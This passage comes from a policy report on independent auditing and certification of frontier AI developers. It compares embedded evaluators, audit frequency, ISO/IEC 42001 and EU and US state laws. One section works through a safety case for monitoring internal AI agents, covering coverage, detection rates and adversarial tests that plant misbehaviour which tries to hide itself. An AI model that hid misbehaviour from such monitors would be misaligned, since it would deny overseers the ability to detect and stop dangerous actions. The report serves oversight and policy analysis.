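| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to the promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the METR team has company laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But six people can't read everything, and a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's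 *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

Accenture's independence is more doubtful. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

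OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

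Under the assurance levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues, Apollo's four-month study has some features of AAL-2 but covers a narrow subject. Transluce's six weeks of work are closer to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper than Apollo's or Transluce's, but its team is far too small for AAL-3.

### Annual audits and seven-week leads

All these assessments can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models stayed at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks through June 2026. About seven such periods fit between annual audits, and about 22 fit into a certificate's three-year life. Different developers take the lead, so a single company may release leading models less often than that, but it also changes its filters, tools and internal models between releases.

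Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of review to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after events such as a release, a major training run or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the settings that change fastest. An audit's conclusion would lapse or be downgraded if a material change undermined its assumptions. An ISO certificate, by contrast, normally stays valid unless the certifier acts.

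If a developer passes an audit in January and its next model crosses a capability threshold in March, the new safeguards would go ten months without an outside check under a yearly schedule. An event-triggered review could test them before release. It could also check repairs after an incident, such as the fixes that METR and Redwood had not verified.

A large developer could afford the fees. Seven AAL-1 reviews a year would cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million at the estimated prices. Delay would probably be a bigger problem. A three-week review would take up 43% of a seven-week lead, and a three-month review would outlast it. For comparison, IT Home reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident.

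The shortage of auditors may be the tighter limit. Five developers with seven reviews each per year would need 35 reviews. Those would occupy two teams full-time if each review took three weeks, and about nine teams if each took three months.

Auditors could save time by reviewing only what has changed, but then somebody has to decide which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on this. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call a change minor or split a large change into several small ones. Public releases and reported incidents are better triggers for a review because outsiders can see them. A new internal model is harder to use this way, since outsiders may not know it exists.

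### What a certificate can contribute

Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A management-system auditor does check this. OpenAI says that standards including ISO/IEC 42001 inform its approach to frontier risk, so the two kinds of assessment could share some evidence.

In an invented example of a safety case for monitoring internal agents, the monitor covers 98% of agent activity and detects 90% of dangerous episodes within that activity, and staff stop 95% of the detected episodes in time. The company therefore stops about 84% of dangerous episodes (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95).

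| Figure | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% coverage | A list of running agents compared with the monitoring records | A management-system auditor with a technical expert |
| 90% detection | Planted misbehaviour, including attempts to hide it | Adversarial testers |
| 95% timely response | Records of past alerts and unannounced drills | A management-system auditor |

If nobody staffs the night shift and timely responses fall to 60%, the company stops only 53% of dangerous episodes. A perfect detector would raise that to only 59%. The argument therefore needs evidence about routine work, although this evidence can't support the 90% detection figure.

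A small team like METR's could use a certifier's work in this way and spend more of its time attacking the monitor. The team would need to get the full audit report, confirm that the audit's scope included internal agents, and recheck a sample of the records. If the scope left out internal agents, or the monitoring system had changed since the audit, the team would have to do the certifier's work itself.

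## What legal weight do certificates and audits carry?

A law can make an audit compulsory, or presume that a company following a certain standard has met a legal duty. It can protect a certified company from lawsuits, or let a court weigh an audit alongside other evidence. None of the main AI laws in Europe, California, Illinois and New York accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a developer controls catastrophic risk.

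| Law or agreement | Who it applies to | What an outsider checks | Criteria | Effect of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring | For most such uses, nothing before sale | The Act, or a harmonised standard | None stated |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Usually the model, if the provider has signed the code of practice | The code and the provider's own risk limits | None stated |
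| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing | None | The developer may cite it when describing its use of standards |
| California SB 813 | Assessors who want state designation | The risks of a system or model, if its developer volunteers | Methods the assessor proposes | None stated, but an audit could become evidence in court |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | State law and recognised industry standards | None stated |
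| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance and internal controls, yearly from 2028 | The Act and the developer's own framework | As under SB 53; it does not replace the audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Nothing | None | None stated |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls | Not reported | None reported |

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three states define a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

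### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards to turn broad duties into detailed instructions. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and, if it accepts the result, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can still show otherwise. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a provider can claim it without a certificate.

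ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create this presumption, because it is not a harmonised standard for the Act. It also fits the Act poorly, because it lets a company set its own objectives. Article 17 instead requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with procedures for testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to authorities. Suppose Alder, the cautious hypothetical developer, also sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Alder's certificate could help show that it has procedures, but the company would still have to show that they meet each part of Article 17.

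CEN and CENELEC have written a separate standard for Article 17, known in draft as prEN 18286. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces it to a May 2023 Commission request and explains that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the whole Act. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* similarly describes a shift from satisfying customers to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider following this standard must therefore start from the law's aims as well as its own.

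The standards bodies approved the text on 12 July 2026 and published it as EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but it creates the presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. Lumenova AI (2025), an AI-governance vendor, noted in a later update that this had not yet happened, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the standard as "Not Harmonized". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date it enters into force. It is unclear whether that date marks a citation or a step in the standards bodies' procedure, so a provider hoping to use the presumption would need to check the Official Journal.

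According to Lumenova AI, even with a citation, the presumption would cover only Article 17(1) and one sentence of Article 11, which deals with technical documentation. Alder would need other evidence that its hiring tool was accurate and secure. The presumption also would not establish whether the model behind the tool could help someone build a weapon.

### The code of practice

That danger falls under a different part of the Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

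The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets criteria in advance for how much risk it will accept, and may proceed with a model only if the model's risk meets them.

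ISO/IEC 42001 has no such duty to stop. If Birch, the developer that released a hazardous model with safeguards, set its limit at 0.5 expected deaths a year, it could not accept two. Birch would propose the limit itself, but the Commission's AI Office could challenge it. Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

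Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, though this carries less legal weight than a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026. A signatory could use an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as evidence that it assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes, but not as a substitute for testing its models.

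### What California asks about standards

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't choose a standard for the developer or require a certificate, so xAI's statement that it "references" ISO/IEC 42001 is probably enough to meet this requirement.

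A certificate can still gain legal force if a developer promises certification in its framework, because SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow that framework. For example, if Birch's framework promised to keep all its frontier models within a certified AI management system, and Birch then narrowed the certificate's scope to customer service, the state could seek a penalty.

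SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, so Birch would take a legal risk by presenting a customer-service certificate as evidence of its biological safeguards. A cautious lawyer will probably recommend a vague reference to the standard, which avoids both problems.

### Who may assess an AI system under SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The act lets California's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must have expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and selection criteria.

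An IVO may therefore assess the risk itself. For example, it could attack Birch's monitor to test whether the monitor stops four attempts in five. An IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law to register, so a group that only evaluates models could plausibly qualify. But the act does not give IVOs a right of access to developers or require developers to hire one.

Under the enacted text, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. California will judge whether the assessor is competent, but it won't set a pass mark for the model. An earlier version defined an "advanced safety standard" as one for judging whether a system substantially exceeds minimum legal requirements, uses emerging best practices and achieves demonstrable safety outcomes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of that version, explains that auditors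 could have assessed systems against such standards. In August 2026 legislators removed the term, along with a proposed commission that would have developed the standards.

Legislators also weakened the rule on independence that month. One draft defined an IVO as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. The final criteria mention only operational and management dependence, and require that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This may not be enough, because polluting plants in the Gujarat trial obtained false readings from auditors they chose and paid.

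SB 813 began with much more legal protection for developers:

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to liability |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

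The first two versions applied to models and applications certified by private bodies that the state attorney general would have designated. Legislators had dropped the presumption by January 2026, so the enacted law does not guarantee legal protection (a "safe harbour") to developers who meet stated conditions.

If the agency identifies ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard under the act, the remaining clause could help either side in a lawsuit over an attack. The developer could show the court a clean audit, or the injured person could point to a nonconformity that the developer had left open. However, the act no longer directs the agency to develop audit standards, and it is unclear how the agency would identify one for this purpose.

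The clause probably changes little, because American courts already treat industry practice in much the same way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Such radios were not yet customary in the industry, but the court held that an industry can't set its own legal standard of care.

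### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, enacted the same day, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, a person must register with the state before offering or conducting a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. The act does not require any developer to have such an audit.

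AB 1405 requires auditors to state which standards they apply, and gives ISO's standards as an example. Auditors must also explain any claims they make about the accuracy or reliability of their methods. In each report, they must state whether the client followed its internal safety rules within the audit's scope, and describe any important gaps in their access. For example, an auditor who saw the policy on monitoring internal agents but not the logs would have to disclose that. The auditor gives the report to the client, but the act doesn't require the client to publish it.

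The act bars auditors from reviewing their own work. It also bars individuals from auditing a company if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job there with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans only seeking, negotiating or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could begin negotiating the day after it ended.

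An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit probably isn't a covered audit, because the certifier checks controls against the standard, not state law. That could change if a developer wrote the standard into its SB 53 framework, since the developer is legally required to follow that framework. The certifier might then have to register.

A certifier that registers as an auditor under AB 1405 could face conflicting rules on advice. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe measures that would fix each deficiency, "if appropriate". ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets an audit team point out opportunities for improvement but forbids it from recommending specific solutions. The words "if appropriate" probably let the certifier comply with both.

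### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

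The auditor checks compliance and assesses the developer's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the compliance audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The requirement to report incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor may not have to check it, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

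| | Illinois audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer's frontier models, including internal use | Whatever the developer proposes and the certifier accepts |
| Criteria | The Act and the developer's framework | The standard and the developer's own rules |
| Frequency | A compliance audit every year | A full audit every three years, with shorter visits between |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer |
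| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with redactions | Usually only the developer and the certifier |
| Possible result of a serious breach | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Loss of the certificate |

A developer can certify its customer-service department and leave out its research division, but it cannot limit the Illinois audit in this way. The audit also gives outsiders more to read, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and describe the reasons for its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can restrict note-taking.

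Developers still largely set the criteria they are audited against. Illinois requires a developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set them. If Birch's framework accepted up to 0.5 expected deaths a year, the auditor would check whether Birch had kept to that limit. Birch could later raise the limit to two, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. Anyone could then criticise the change, but the auditor would have no clear ground for calling it a breach.

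The Act doesn't say how deeply the auditor must look. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor could satisfy this by confirming that Birch ran its biological tests, without repeating any. The Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would help readers tell a brief review from a deep one.

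The penalty for a first violation can be less than the cost of a deep audit. The penalty is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level costs $1 million or more, so a developer concerned only with money could find it cheaper to pay the first penalty. But a cheaper audit could satisfy the Act, and a large company that openly skipped a safety audit would suffer in other ways.

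An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace the audit required by the Illinois Act, but an auditor could use certification records as evidence about internal controls. The Act accepts as a substitute only a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated and that requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Act also leaves existing legal duties and remedies intact, so a favorable audit doesn't protect a developer from other claims.

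### New York and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' comparison shows that the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, register with the state and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A developer can meet that duty by describing its practice. The law doesn't require an independent audit or specify any effect for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

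On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

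If the external auditor looked only at internal controls, a certification body could do much of the audit, and a company might offer its ISO/IEC 42001 audit as a start. But the accord's reported terms don't include a standard or specify who would judge the result. The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts only federal rules that require an audit. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might still face a claim that it had deceived customers or investors.

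### Should recognition protect developers?

Supporters of legal recognition expect it to create a market for skilled assessors. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, called SB 813 and AB 1405 a "thoughtful and durable framework" in June, when SB 813 still included advanced safety standards. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* suggests that SB 813 could support an ecosystem of independent evaluators. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack audit experience. A firm is more likely to train people for this work if it knows clients will need them every year.

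SB 813 does much less to create demand for assessments than a compulsory audit would. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that volunteers must pay for the assessment and may create a document that an injured person can later use in court. PS-Prep, the US disaster-preparedness programme, attracted few firms when it offered little in return for certification. Supporters of a safe harbour can fairly argue that some legal protection would give developers a reason to take part.

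The danger is that the protection may be worth more than the safety it buys. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the original bill as granting "civil immunity" for harms caused by certified AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage, from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $25 million of expected damage a year, so it is well worth buying. The developer's own saving depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for:

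| Legal effect of a certificate | Developer's expected saving a year | Worth $10 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the developer pays for all harm | $25 million | Yes |
| It defeats half of the claims | $12.5 million | Yes |
| It defeats three-quarters of the claims | $6.25 million | No |
| It defeats every claim | Nothing | No |

The table assumes that the developer can get the certificate without the safeguard. If the certifier required the safeguard, the legal protection would reward the developer for buying it. The original SB 813 was stronger than ISO/IEC 42001 in this respect, because it would have required private certifiers to present plans for acceptable mitigation of risk and to withdraw certification from models that failed their requirements. But developers would have chosen among certifiers, which could have competed by setting weaker requirements.

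Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a safe harbour against certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Data breaches are common, so courts and insurers can learn which precautions work, and legislators can revise the list of frameworks. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to learn from. ISO/IEC 42001 would be a particularly poor basis for a similar defence, because a developer could obtain the certificate with a risk limit it wrote itself.

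Illinois avoids this trade by requiring audits without changing liability. Its main weakness as a source of demand is the small number of audits it would require. If five developers qualify, there will be five compulsory audits a year, which may be too few to sustain several specialist firms. Other states could add to demand by adopting the same rule, but they would add little if they accepted the same audit report.
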